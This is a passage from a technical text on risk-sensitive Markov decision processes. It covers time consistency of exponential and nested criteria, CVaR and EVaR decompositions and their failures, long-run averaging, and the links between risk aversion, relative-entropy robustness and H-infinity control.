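Jaquette's theorem extends this pattern to any MDP with finitely many states and actions. Some optimal policy for the discounted exponential criterion is "ultimately stationary", meaning that it may change from date to date at first but follows a single stationary rule from some date onwards.

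### Why the plan settles down

Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control*, give a new proof of this theorem. They report that they could not reproduce two key inequalities in the original proof and that another step was wrong as stated.

Their proof first considers small θ. The value of a fixed stationary policy is a real-analytic function of θ, so the values of two policies either coincide everywhere or cross only finitely often on any bounded interval. A finite MDP has finitely many stationary policies, so their ranking stays the same for all θ below some positive threshold, and the same one is best throughout that range.

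For small θ, no policy that changes over time does better than the best stationary policy. Suppose a different first action, followed by that stationary policy, did better for all small θ. Because later decisions use even smaller parameters, the same change would also help at the second step, the third, and so on. In the limit, this would produce a better stationary policy, which contradicts the choice of the best one. A similar argument shows that the actions of any other plan can be replaced one by one with those of the stationary policy without lowering the plan's value. Whatever θ the agent starts with, θβᵗ is small enough after finitely many steps, and from then on the stationary policy is optimal.

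The proof also gives the final rule, which maximises expected discounted return. If several policies tie, the rule picks the one with the lowest second moment, then the highest third moment, and so on. In the distant future, risk aversion therefore affects only the choice between policies with the same expected discounted return.

One of the paper's numerical examples is a repeated lottery with a prize of 7. In each lottery, the agent can pay 1 for an 80% chance of winning, pay nothing for a 50% chance, or receive 1 and have a 20% chance. With θ = 1 and β = 0.95, the best plan takes the 1 in the first four lotteries and then always pays for the 80% chance. This plan is worth 22.8, compared with 21.4 for the best stationary policy.

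The final rule can differ from the policy that is best for the long-run exponential rate. Bäuerle and colleagues show that, under conditions that make the influence of the starting point fade, the agent's first decision rule is optimal for that rate when β is close enough to 1. In the recoverable example at θ = 0.01, the long-run optimum is to hold for ever. The discounted agent's rule matches this optimum at date 0 but differs from it from date 102 on. A designer who uses a high discount factor as a stand-in for the long-run rate should therefore use the first rule of the discounted plan rather than the final one.

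Two further findings limit the theorem's usefulness. The paper cites an earlier counterexample showing that with infinitely many states, an ultimately stationary optimal policy may not exist. Also, the range of θ in which a single stationary policy is optimal can change abruptly with the discount factor. In one example, the range extends to 3.49 at β = ½ but shrinks towards zero as β approaches ½ from either side. This happens because a risk-neutral agent is indifferent between two lotteries at β = ½ but prefers the more volatile one when β is close to ½, by so little that very slight risk aversion reverses the preference.

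### The nested alternative

An agent can avoid fading caution by applying the risk measure again at every step. Let c_θ[·] be the exponential certainty equivalent over the next state y. The static criterion leads to the equation

w(x, θ) = max over a of { r(x, a) + β c_βθ[w(y, βθ)] },

and the nested criterion to

V(x) = max over a of { r(x, a) + β c_θ[V(y)] }.

The only difference is that the static equation passes a smaller parameter, βθ, to the next period. The nested equation uses θ every time, so the agent faces the same problem whenever it returns to a state, and the same action is best. Written out, the nested equation for the exponential criterion is

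V(x) = max over a of { r(x, a) − (β/θ) ln Σ q(y | x, a) exp(−θV(y)) }.

*Risk-Sensitive Markov Control Processes* (Shen, Stannat and Obermayer, 2011) also places the discount factor β outside each risk measure, and it allows measures that are risk-averse in some states and risk-seeking in others. The position of β matters only for measures that depend on the scale of rewards. A coherent measure, such as CVaR, gives the same result whether the agent discounts the gamble or its certainty equivalent.

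Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz prove that the nested equation has exactly one bounded solution when rewards are bounded. Their proof requires only that a better return never has a lower certainty equivalent and that adding a constant to the return raises its certainty equivalent by that constant. Both the exponential criterion and CVaR meet these conditions. Let v₁ and v₂ be two guesses for V, and let d be the largest difference between them in any state. Then v₁ ≤ v₂ + d everywhere, so the certainty equivalent of v₁ exceeds that of v₂ by at most d. The same bound holds with the guesses swapped, so after multiplication by β, the right-hand sides of the equation differ by at most βd. Each round of value iteration therefore multiplies the error by at most β, as in the risk-neutral case, and the guesses converge to a single V. Choosing a maximising action in each state gives an optimal stationary policy.

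In the running example the reward depends on whether an accident happens, so it belongs inside the risk measure. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, set up the recursion this way. Applied to the recoverable version, their recursion is V = max{c_θ[r]} + βV, where the maximum is over holding and pushing. At θ = 0.01, the agent holds at every date and V is 100. In Jaquette's example, the nested agent is always cautious, which it values at 1.40. It values being cautious once and bold afterwards at 1.17, and always being bold at 0.46.

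A time-consistent agent can still be unsafe. At θ = 0.003, the nested agent pushes at every date in both the terminal and recoverable versions. It accepts the same hazard each time and never revises its plan, although an accident is certain to happen eventually.

Without discounting, βθ equals θ and the two equations are the same, so the static and nested values coincide for the exponential criterion. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz state that the two values coincide for every measure in the family they study, which includes CVaR. But this depends on the tower property, which CVaR lacks. Suppose an agent loses either 1 or nothing on each of two independent fair coin tosses, and CVaR averages over the worst half of outcomes. The total loss is 2 with probability ¼ and 1 with probability ½, so the static value is −1.5. Applying CVaR at each step gives a loss of 1 for each toss, so the nested value is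 −2.

### Early and late news

The drawback of nesting is that the value depends on when the agent learns something, even if it can't act on the information. Suppose there is a 1% chance that, 100 periods from now, the agent will have to pay 1,000, with θ = 0.01 and β = 0.99.

If the agent finds out today whether it must pay, it faces a gamble over a discounted loss of 366, with a certainty equivalent of about −32. If it finds out only when the payment is due, the nested criterion applies to the full loss of 1,000, giving a certainty equivalent of about −540, which is then discounted to −198. The agent would therefore give up as much as 165 today to find out early, even though the probability, amount and date of payment are the same in both cases. Under the static criterion, the value is −32 in both cases.

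Two returns with the same distribution can therefore have different nested values, so a nested value does not measure the risk of the total and can't be calculated from a simulated distribution of lifetime returns. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz find the static form somewhat easier to interpret for this reason. Bäuerle and Glauner give the nested value a kind of overall meaning for coherent measures by showing that it equals an expected cost under the worst choice of probabilities from a given set.

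In 1978 the economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus gave axioms for preferences over the timing of news, and in 1989 Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin extended the approach to infinite horizons. Their recursive form uses one parameter for aversion to risk and another for the willingness to shift consumption between dates. In ordinary discounted utility, one determines the other, which many economists regard as a defect. A preference for early news may fairly describe people who dislike waiting. It is harder to justify for a reservoir controller or an investment fund whose owners care only about the final result.

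### Tracking the discount weight

An agent can also keep the static criterion and enlarge the state so that a Bellman equation applies. For the exponential criterion, it needs only the current discount weight z, which starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of β each period. The equation becomes

V(x, z) = max over a of { z r(x, a) − (1/θ) ln Σ q(y | x, a) exp(−θV(y, βz)) }.

In the recoverable example, the optimal rule is to hold if z is above 0.36 and push otherwise. This rule is stationary in the enlarged state, even though it changes over time in the original state. Tracking z adds only modest computation in a finite MDP because z takes only the values 1, β, β² and so on. If the agent knows a date by which the plan stops changing, it can evaluate the rule used from then on and work backwards to date 0.

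Other utility functions need a second variable y for the discounted reward collected so far, because past gains and losses then affect the next choice. For a utility function u, the equation is

V(x, y, z) = max over a of Σ q(x′ | x, a) V(x′, y + z r(x, a), βz).

Each step adds the new reward, at its current weight z, to the running total y and then multiplies z by β. The utility u applies only to the final total. The same equation covers CVaR and related measures, which Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz write as the largest value of η + E[u(R − η)] over all sure amounts η. The agent solves the enlarged problem from y = −η for each η, then picks the best η. Value iteration gives a lower bound on the value if it starts with the lowest possible future rewards, and an upper bound if it starts with the highest. Because y can take a continuum of values, the agent can usually solve the enlarged problem only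 approximately, even when the original problem has just a few states.

### Is consistency a requirement of rationality?

Some argue that rationality requires time consistency because an agent without it can pay twice to end up where it started. In the recoverable example, an agent that foresees its own replanning expects to hold for ever, which is worth 100. At date 0, it would therefore pay up to 23 for a device that forces it to push from date 102 onwards. At date 102, with the risk parameter reset to 0.01, being forced to push is worth about −1,640, so the agent would pay more than 1,700 to have the device removed, even though it has learned nothing new about the world. A second argument is that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, so two agents in the same state with the same prospects should choose alike, even if one started work 102 periods earlier.

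The opposing view attributes this loss to resetting the clock, not to the static criterion. An agent that remembers z has no reason to abandon its plan. If it re-solves the problem at date 102 with θβ¹⁰², pushing is still optimal, so nobody can sell it the device and later charge it for removal. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz likewise note that the policy in Jaquette's example is inconsistent only among rules that ignore the extra variables. On this view, an investment fund that answers for its total return since it opened has good reason to remember when it opened. A criterion that ignored the date would misrepresent the fund's aims, and with nesting the fund would also pay for useless news.

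Much of the case for nested measures is practical. Shen and colleagues let the risk measure depend only on the current state, partly because optimising over an unlimited horizon becomes computationally infeasible if the measure depends on the whole history. Bäuerle and Glauner cite a proof that the only time-consistent risk measures are those that iterate static ones. This result does not require θ to be constant, because the static exponential criterion is also an iteration, in which θ is multiplied by β at each step.

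The argument about exploitation therefore rules out only an agent that resets its risk parameter and ignores the fact that it will do so again, which is a weaker conclusion than its defenders want. It does not decide between a static agent that keeps to its plan and a nested agent. For rare catastrophes, that choice depends on who bears the losses. The static agent is willing to push at date 102 only because it counts an accident then as a third as bad as one today. This may be right for an investor comparing sums of money at different dates, but it is hard to defend if the accident harms people who are alive at date 102, because their loss is no smaller for happening later.

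The reason for discounting also matters. If β represents a 1% chance that the process ends after each period, the designer can include that chance in the transition probabilities and leave the rewards undiscounted. This changes the exponential criterion but not the expected return. With a random ending, θ stays at 0.01 for as long as the process runs, so the agent in the recoverable example holds at every date. Its policy is stationary and time-consistent, and it has no preference about the timing of news. However, the criterion can break down, as it does for total reward.

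## Averaging over the worst outcomes: conditional value-at-risk

The exponential criterion can take almost its whole value from runs that nobody will ever see, and designers find θ hard to choose. Many banks and engineers instead pick a fraction α, such as 5%, and judge a gamble by its worst outcomes up to that fraction. The simplest measure of this kind is the value-at-risk (VaR) threshold:

VaR_α[R] = the largest z for which P(R < z) ≤ α.

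Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction α, equals the mean at α = 1 and approaches the worst possible return as α shrinks to zero. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula that turns this average into an optimisation problem:

CVaR_α[R] = max over z of { z − (1/α) E[(z − R)⁺] },

where (z − R)⁺ is the shortfall below z, or zero if R is above z. The VaR attains the maximum. At that z, dividing the expected shortfall by α gives the average shortfall within the tail, and subtracting it from z gives the tail's average return.

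### One push

A push in the recoverable version returns −998 with probability 1 in 10,000 and 2 otherwise. Its VaR at 1% is 2, compared with 1 for holding, so an agent that maximises VaR pushes. It would still push if an accident reduced the return by a billion, because the accident does not affect VaR unless α is below 0.01%.

For any α of 0.01% or more, the CVaR of a push is 2 − 0.1/α. At α = 10% this equals 1, the same as holding, so the agent holds when α is below 10%. At α = 1%, the CVaR of a push is −8.

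The 0.1 in this formula is the expected loss from an accident, which is its probability times its size. Only this product affects the CVaR here, so a loss of 10 million that happens once in 100 million pushes also gives a CVaR of −8 at α = 1%. When the only bad outcome is an accident rarer than α, a CVaR agent behaves like a risk-neutral agent that multiplies the hazard by 1/α. Unlike the exponential agent, it is no more averse to a larger, rarer loss with the same expected value.

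CVaR is coherent, so changing the unit of reward never changes the choice, and the CVaR of combined risks is never worse than the sum of their separate CVaRs. The earlier investment, which loses 1,000 with probability 4%, has a CVaR of −800 at α = 5%. Two independent investments of this kind have a combined CVaR of −1,032, which is better than the sum of −1,600. Because CVaR is coherent, it also equals the lowest mean return over all probability models that multiply the probability of each outcome by at most 1/α. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) uses this form. For a push at α = 1%, the worst such model raises the chance of an accident from 0.01% to 1%.

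### Why the past matters

Suppose a storm lowers the agent's total return by 1,000 with probability 0.5%, and the agent then chooses once between holding and pushing in the recoverable version. Its objective is to maximize the CVaR of this return at α = 1%.

| Plan | CVaR at 1% |
|---|---|
| Always hold | −499.00 |
| Always push | −508.00 |
| Push after a storm, otherwise hold | −498.55 |

After a storm, every possible total lies in the worst 1%, so only the mean matters, and the agent pushes because pushing has the higher mean. If there was no storm, an accident would put the total in the worst 1%, so the agent holds. The two gambles are the same in both cases, but the best action depends on what the agent has already lost. The agent therefore stops being cautious immediately after a disaster, which few dam operators would want.

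Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, solve such problems by adding one number to the state. They count costs, with C for the total discounted cost, and first fix a threshold s above which costs matter. Let w(x, s) be the lowest achievable expected excess E[(C − s)⁺] from state x. If the next period costs c, the rest of the process faces the threshold (s − c)/β. This gives the Bellman equation

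w(x, s) = β min over a of E[ w(x′, (s − c)/β) ],

where the expected value is over the cost c and next state x′. The current threshold contains all the agent needs to know about its past costs. Once it falls below zero, an overrun is certain because future costs are never negative, and the agent simply minimises expected cost.

The outer search then picks the s that minimises s + w(x, s)/α. The agent starts with that s as its threshold and follows the corresponding policy, updating the threshold as costs arrive. Bäuerle and Ott prove that this works for finite horizons, and for infinite ones with discounting, if costs are bounded and the model meets some continuity conditions. As with the discount weight earlier, an agent that keeps its updated threshold has no reason to change the plan, but one that resets α to 1% after the storm would hold instead of pushing.

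### The decomposition by risk level

The outer search requires solving a separate problem for each starting threshold. Chow and colleagues proposed avoiding this search by tracking the risk level α instead. They built on a result by Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler about a fixed policy. The worst 1% of all runs contains some fraction of the runs through each next state, and that fraction becomes the new risk level in that state. In the storm example, half of the tail under the best plan consists of storm runs. The tail therefore includes 100% of the runs with a storm and about 0.5% of those without one.

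Let ζ(y) be the share of the tail that passes through the next state y. The proposed equation, written for rewards, is

V(x, α) = max over a of { r(x, a) + β min over ζ of Σ ζ(y) V(y, αζ(y)/q(y | x, a)) },

where the shares ζ(y) add up to 1 and none exceeds q(y | x, a)/α. Each round of value iteration shrinks the error by β, as in the risk-neutral case. Since α can take any value between 0 and 1, Chow and colleagues computed V on a grid of levels and interpolated between them. A single computation then seemed to give the optimal policy for every level at once, with a bound on the error.

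*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proved that the equation can give the wrong answer, no matter how fine the grid is. In the paper's counterexample, the process starts in state A or state B with equal probability. State B always gives a reward of 10. In state A, the agent can choose a safe action with a reward of 0 or a risky one with a reward of 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. The risk level is α = 50%.

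If the agent plays safe, the worst half of outcomes are all zeros, so the CVaR is 0. If it takes the risk, the worst half consists of the loss of 50, which has an overall probability of 20%, and payments of 10, which make up the remaining 30 percentage points. The CVaR is then (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. Randomising between the actions does not improve on playing safe, so the best achievable CVaR is 0.

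Now let ζ be the share of the tail that passes through A. Because A has probability 50%, the risk level there is also ζ. The decomposition gives

- 10 − 10ζ for the safe action,
- the larger of 10 − 60ζ and 90ζ − 50 for the risky action.

Minimising over ζ for each action separately gives the correct CVaR, which is 0 (at ζ = 1) for the safe action and −14 (at ζ = 0.4) for the risky one. But the proposed equation takes the better action at each ζ before minimising over ζ. This gives 4, at ζ = 0.6, a value that no policy achieves. Both actions are equally good in A at that ζ, so the algorithm may return the risky one, whose true CVaR is −14.

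The error comes from swapping the order of two choices. The agent first commits to a policy, and that policy determines which outcomes form the tail, but in the equation the agent can choose a different action for each hypothetical tail. Chow and colleagues assumed that the order made no difference.

The decomposition still evaluates a fixed policy correctly, and the method of Bäuerle and Ott is unaffected. VaR has a decomposition that is valid for choosing policies as well as evaluating them, because VaR is a maximum over ways of dividing up the tail, and two maximisations can be done in either order. For EVaR, a similar published decomposition fails even for a fixed policy. Several later algorithms had relied on the claim for CVaR, including one for planning the motion of automated vehicles.

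### Tail aversion disappears when results average out

Over unlimited time, the choice of solution method matters less than a property of CVaR itself. Let A_n be the average reward per period over n periods, and suppose it settles at the same long-run mean μ in almost every run. Because CVaR scales with the return, the CVaR of the total divided by n is the CVaR of A_n. Putting z = μ into the optimisation formula gives

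μ − (1/α) E[(μ − A_n)⁺] ≤ CVaR_α[A_n] ≤ E[A_n].

If rewards are bounded, the expected shortfall on the left tends to zero and E[A_n] tends to μ. The CVaR per period therefore tends to the mean for every fixed α. For independent periods with standard deviation σ, the gap between the two is at most σ/(2α√n).

The same happens with EVaR. For independent periods, its definition implies that for every θ,

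EVaR_α[total]/n ≥ c_θ[one period] + (ln α)/(θn).

As n grows, the last term vanishes. θ can then be made as small as one likes, which brings the certainty equivalent c_θ arbitrarily close to the mean. Under the exponential criterion itself, θ is fixed and the value per period never changes. The table gives the value per period of always pushing in the recoverable version, where the mean is 1.9 and holding is worth 1.

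| Number of pushes | CVaR at 1% | EVaR at 1% | Exponential, θ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8.00 | −572 | −0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | −0.17 | −0.93 |
| 10,000 | 1.56 | 1.47 | −0.93 |
| 100,000 | 1.81 | 1.79 | −0.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.87 | 1.87 | −0.93 |

At α = 1%, always pushing has a better CVaR than always holding once the agent plans for more than about 2,150 periods. Chow and colleagues show that CVaR equals the lowest mean return an opponent can cause by multiplying the transition probabilities at every step, if the product of these factors along any path is at most 1/α. This explains the trend. At α = 1%, the product can be at most 100 over the whole path, which allows a factor of only about 1.0005 per period when spread evenly over 10,000 periods.

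The result also applies to choosing between policies. If the policy with the best long-run mean has the same average in almost every run, its CVaR per period approaches that mean. No other policy can do better in the limit, because CVaR never exceeds the mean. Over a long enough horizon, a CVaR agent therefore gains almost nothing per period by departing from the risk-neutral policy.

To stay cautious, the agent would have to lower α exponentially as the horizon grows. An EVaR agent that plans for 10,000 periods prefers always holding to always pushing only if α is below about 8 in 10 million. For 100,000 periods, α must be below about 10⁻⁶¹, and no one can estimate probabilities as small as these.

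In the recoverable version, being less cautious is mostly justified, because an agent that refuses to push gives up a gain that is nearly certain over 10,000 periods. But this assumes the agent knows the hazard and can cover the loss from each accident when it happens.

### Histories that end differently

Everything above depends on almost every run having the same long-run average, which is no longer true when the catastrophe is terminal. An agent that then pushes 512 times and holds for ever has a long-run average of 1 if it survives and 0 if it doesn't. The chance of an accident is just under 5%, so the mean of the long-run average is about 0.95, but its CVaR at 5% is almost zero. Waiting longer does not change either number.

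For bounded rewards, as the number of periods n grows, the CVaR of the total reward divided by n tends to the CVaR of the random long-run average. Fluctuations within each run average out, so only differences between runs affect this limit. Suppose an agent earns 1 per period and can make a one-time upgrade. With probability 1 − f the upgrade permanently raises its income to 1.1 per period, and with probability f it permanently ends its income.

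| Long-run value per period | f = 1% | f = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| CVaR at 5% | 0.88 | 1.10 |
| EVaR at 5% | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| Exponential criterion, any θ above zero | 0 | 0 |

The risk-neutral agent accepts the upgrade if f is below 9.1%, and the CVaR agent if f is below about 0.45%. The exponential agent refuses at any positive f, because over enough periods the runs with no income dominate its expectation. The EVaR agent falls between these two, but still refuses when f is one in a million. Of the three cautious criteria, only CVaR treats a 1% chance of permanent ruin as serious and a one-in-a-million chance as nearly negligible. Whether this is desirable depends on how bad ruin is, because a long-run average of zero may describe both a closed business and an extinct species.

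An unknown hazard can divide histories in the same way, even without a terminal catastrophe. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the hazard in the recoverable version is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. Always pushing then averages −8 per period in the long run with probability 1%, and 1.9 otherwise. Its CVaR at 1% stays at −8 however long the agent works, because repetition does not average out an error that is the same in every period.

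### Nested CVaR

Under nested CVaR, the agent's caution does not fade, because it applies CVaR afresh at every step. In the recoverable version, it holds in every period if α is below 10% and pushes in every period if α is above 10%.

In the terminal version with discounting, the agent acts as if the hazard were p/α, so at α = 20% it treats the hazard of 1 in 10,000 as 1 in 2,000. The immediate loss of 1,000 in an accident then lowers the mean reward of a push to 1.5, only 0.5 more than holding earns. If the later income at stake is worth more than 1,000, the expected loss of that income exceeds this gain, so the agent holds if β is above about 0.999. The risk-neutral threshold is about 0.9999.

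The static criterion can raise the probability of a whole path by a factor of at most 1/α. The nested criterion can apply this factor at each step, so the distortions multiply. At α = 5%, it can raise the probability of one bad event by a factor of up to 20, and of two in succession by up to 400. Chow and colleagues describe nested measures as very conservative for this reason.

Without discounting, nested CVaR can be infinitely bad even in a transient MDP, as Su and colleagues prove with the one-state process used earlier. If the probability of continuing is at least α, the tail consists entirely of runs that continue. Nested CVaR is therefore calculated as if the process continues at every step. Their result contradicts a published theorem on nested risk measures in shortest-path problems.

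With a cost of 0.2 per step and a 90% chance of continuing, the static CVaR at α = 10% is about −6.4, but the nested CVaR is minus infinity. The nested CVaR is finite only when α is above 90%, where it is barely risk-averse. At α = 95%, for example, it is −3.8. Nested EVaR is also minus infinity in this example.

Dividing by the number of periods makes the criterion finite again. *Planning and Learning in Average Risk-Aware MDPs* (Wang and Delage, 2025) extends relative value iteration to the long-run average of nested risk measures and adds two Q-learning algorithms for agents that do not know the model. It proves that relative value iteration and one of the Q-learning algorithms converge to the optimum.

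### The CVaR of a single period

An agent may care about bad periods as well as a bad total. Xia and Glynn (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run CVaR Criterion*, give the example of investors who find large swings hard to bear even if the final result is good. Their criterion is the CVaR of each period's cost, averaged over all periods. They assume that under each policy, the process settles into a long-run distribution that does not depend on the starting state, so the criterion equals the CVaR of the one-period cost under that distribution.

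For a fixed threshold y, they replace each cost c by

y + (1/α)(c − y)⁺.

Minimising the long-run average of these modified costs is an ordinary MDP problem, and some deterministic stationary policy solves it. Minimising the result over y then gives the lowest CVaR. The best y is always one of the costs that occur in the model, so the agent can find the global optimum by solving one MDP for each distinct cost.

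Xia and Glynn also propose a faster method that resembles policy iteration. Each round sets y to the current policy's VaR and then improves the policy for the modified costs. The improvement lowers the average modified cost, and updating y to the new policy's VaR cannot raise it, so the CVaR falls in every round until the policy stops changing. The final policy may be only a local optimum, meaning that mixing in a small amount of any other policy would not lower the CVaR.

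They tested the method on an investor who divides $10,000 between a safe asset and a risky one each day and wants to limit the average loss over the worst 34% of outcomes. The method usually finished in two or three rounds, but its final CVaR was either 4.43 or 12.58, depending on the starting policy. They suggest running it from several starting policies and keeping the best result.

In the earlier example, a crisis costs 1 per period and lasts ten periods on average. The three ways of applying CVaR at 5% give very different long-run costs per period.

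| Criterion | Crisis starts with probability 1 in 10,000 | Crisis starts with probability 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR of the total, divided by n | 0.0010 | 0.00000001 |
| CVaR of a single period | 0.020 | 0.0000002 |
| Nested CVaR, divided by n | 1 | 1 |

The first row is the ordinary average, and the second is 20 times as large because crises occupy far less than 5% of the time. In the nested case, losses are evaluated as if a crisis never ends once it has begun, so how rare crises are makes no difference.

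The single-period criterion remains risk-averse over an infinite horizon, but it doesn't depend on the order of events. A system that spends 0.1% of its time in crisis gets the same value whether it has many one-day crises or a single crisis that lasts for years. For a reservoir or a power grid, the long crisis could be far worse.

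## Risk aversion as protection against a wrong model

CVaR and EVaR each equal the lowest mean return over a limited set of probability models. The exponential criterion also minimizes over models, but it considers all of them and adds to the mean return a penalty for distance from the reference model, which is the agent's best estimate of the probabilities. Risk aversion therefore also gives some protection against errors in that estimate, such as underestimating a hazard.

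### The variational formula

The charge uses relative entropy, which measures how far a model Q departs from the reference model P:

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) ln[Q(y)/P(y)], with the sum over outcomes y.

It is zero if the models agree, and infinite if Q gives any probability to an outcome that P rules out. For a random return R, the variational formula is

−(1/θ) ln E_P[exp(−θR)] = min over Q of { E_Q[R] + (1/θ) D(Q‖P) }.

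To prove it, let Z = E_P[exp(−θR)] and let Q* be the pessimistic model described earlier, which multiplies each probability P(y) by exp(−θR(y))/Z. For this "exponentially tilted" model, ln[Q*(y)/P(y)] = −θR(y) − ln Z. Any other model Q then satisfies D(Q‖P) = D(Q‖Q*) − θE_Q[R] − ln Z, and rearranging gives

E_Q[R] + (1/θ) D(Q‖P) = −(1/θ) ln Z + (1/θ) D(Q‖Q*).

The first term on the right is the exponential criterion, which does not depend on Q. The second is never negative and is zero only when Q = Q*, so the tilted model is the unique worst case. Anugu and colleagues state the same result for bounded functions on general spaces, with integrals in place of sums.

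In the recoverable version of the running example, the agent is indifferent between holding and pushing at θ ≈ 0.003617. Tilting multiplies the odds of an accident by exp(1,000θ) ≈ 37.2, so the feared hazard is

0.0001 × 37.2/(0.9999 + 0.0001 × 37.2) ≈ 0.00371, or about 1 in 270.

The relative entropy of this model is

0.00371 ln(0.00371/0.0001) + 0.99629 ln(0.99629/0.9999) ≈ 0.0134 − 0.0036 = 0.0098 nats per period.

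Dividing by θ gives a penalty of 2.71. The mean reward of a push at the feared hazard is −1.71, and adding the penalty gives 1, the value of holding.

| Hazard in the alternative model | Mean reward of a push | Charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.90 | 0 | 1.90 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 1.39 |
| about 1 in 270 | −1.71 | 2.71 | 1.00 |
| 1 in 100 | −8.00 | 10.01 | 2.01 |

A hazard of 1 in 100 would do more harm, but the extra penalty would exceed the extra harm. Mean rewards and penalties both add up over n independent pushes, so the worst model raises the hazard to 1 in 270 on each push.

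### A game against nature

The formula turns planning into a game. The agent chooses a policy, and an imaginary opponent, conventionally called nature, chooses the transition probabilities and incurs a penalty for distorting them. With discounting, this game gives another explanation of why the static criterion becomes less cautious over time. Nature's penalty is 1/θ per nat at every date, but the harm it can do at date t shrinks by a factor of βᵗ, so a given distortion stops being worthwhile if it comes late enough. This does not happen under the nested criterion, because the penalty shrinks along with the harm.

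For the long-run rate λ, Biswas and Borkar report a version of the game for finite MDPs. With costs c(x, a), nature's transition probabilities q̃ and a general θ,

λ = min over policies, max over q̃, of the long-run average of c(x, a) − (1/θ) D(q̃(· | x)‖q(· | x, a)).

Here λ is the rate from the worst starting state, and the agent may randomise between actions. The minimum and maximum can be taken in either order. Nature chooses the entire transition matrix in this game, so the agent's actions do not move the process. They affect only the cost and the penalty on nature's choice, so a good policy makes harmful transitions heavily penalised.

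This explains why the rarity of a crisis hardly mattered in the earlier two-state example, where a crisis causes a loss of 1 per period and continues with probability 0.9. At θ = 0.2 and a hazard of 1 in 10,000, a crisis under nature's best model starts with probability 9% in each calm period and lasts about 9,000 periods. If the hazard is 1 in a billion, the probability is still 9%, but crises last about 900 million periods. Starting a rarer crisis incurs a larger relative-entropy penalty, but less often. Similarly, in the terminal version of the running example, making the first push fatal incurs a penalty of ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2 nats only once, so it vanishes from a long-run average.

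Nature could also face a fixed limit on relative entropy instead of a penalty. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP* (2022) relates λ to the highest average cost over all transition matrices with an average relative entropy of at most η per period. It follows from the game with the penalty that this highest cost is at most λ + η/θ for every θ.

### Linear systems and H-infinity control

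Linear systems with Gaussian noise show how this protection works in engineering. Suppose a controller tries to keep a quantity x near zero. It moves according to

x_(t+1) = A x_t + B u_t + ε_t,

where u is the control and the noise ε has mean zero and variance σ². Each period costs x² + k u². The eigenvalue equation for λ has a solution of the form ψ(x) = exp(θsx²), where s is a number to be found. Its derivation needs one integral. If m = Ax + Bu is the expected next position,

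E[exp(θs(m + ε)²)] = (1 − 2θσ²s)^(−1/2) exp(θs̃m²), with s̃ = s/(1 − 2θσ²s),

provided that 2θσ²s is below 1. Otherwise the expected value is infinite. Choosing u to minimise x² + ku² + s̃(Ax + Bu)² and matching the coefficients of x² gives a modified Riccati equation:

s = 1 + A²/(1/s + B²/k − 2θσ²).

At θ = 0, this is the standard equation of LQG control. The long-run rate is λ = −(1/2θ) ln(1 − 2θσ²s).

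When A, B, k and σ² all equal 1, the solution is s = ½ + √(¼ + 1/(1 − 2θ)), and the best control is u = −(s − 1)x.

| θ | Control | Ordinary average cost | Exponential rate λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.62x | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 0.1 | −0.72x | 1.65 | 2.12 |
| 0.2 | −0.88x | 1.81 | 3.50 |
| 0.24 | −0.97x | 1.95 | 6.14 |
| 0.25 | −x | 2.00 | infinite |

A more risk-averse controller corrects deviations more strongly. At θ = 0.2, the worst-case noise it is designed for has four times the true variance and pushes the state away from zero by an average of 0.35x. At θ = 0.25, the controller cancels the whole deviation in every period. The state then equals the latest noise, the cost in each period is 2ε², and the expected value of exp(2θε²) is infinite. No controller can make the expected exponential cost finite at this θ, so this is the breakdown point of the problem. The risk-neutral controller's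 exponential cost becomes infinite at a much lower θ, about 0.138.

H-infinity control leads to the same equation without any probabilities. Shifting the mean of the noise by w gives a relative entropy of w²/(2σ²) nats, which, divided by θ, is a penalty of γ²w² with γ² = 1/(2θσ²). H-infinity control replaces the noise with a disturbance w chosen by an opponent who maximises the total of x² + ku² − γ²w². Solving this game gives the modified Riccati equation. If the game has a finite value, a system that starts at zero never accumulates a cost above γ² times the sum of the squared disturbances, so γ limits how strongly the system can amplify a disturbance.

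The smallest achievable γ, which is √2 ≈ 1.41 in the example, corresponds to the breakdown point. Against a steady disturbance of 1, the risk-neutral controller lets x settle at 1.62 with u = −1, so the combined size √(x² + u²) is 1.90. The controller at the breakdown point keeps this to 1.41. Raising θ from zero to 0.25 thus changes the controller from the one with the best average performance to the one with the best worst-case performance.

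Glover and Doyle established this connection between Jacobson's games, Whittle's risk-sensitive control and H-infinity control. Biswas and Borkar describe a similar link for nonlinear systems, in which the noise variance σ² shrinks towards zero while θ grows, so that 2θσ² stays equal to 1/γ². For a class of stable, uncontrolled systems that have bounded output and start at rest, amplification stays within γ if and only if the exponential rate tends to zero.

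### A guarantee for the true model

Because the exponential criterion is a minimum over all models, it also gives a bound for each of them. If the true model is Q, then

E_Q[R] ≥ c_θ[R] − (1/θ) D(Q‖P),

where c_θ is the exponential certainty equivalent under the reference model. The agent can calculate c_θ without knowing Q, and needs only a limit on how wrong its model might be.

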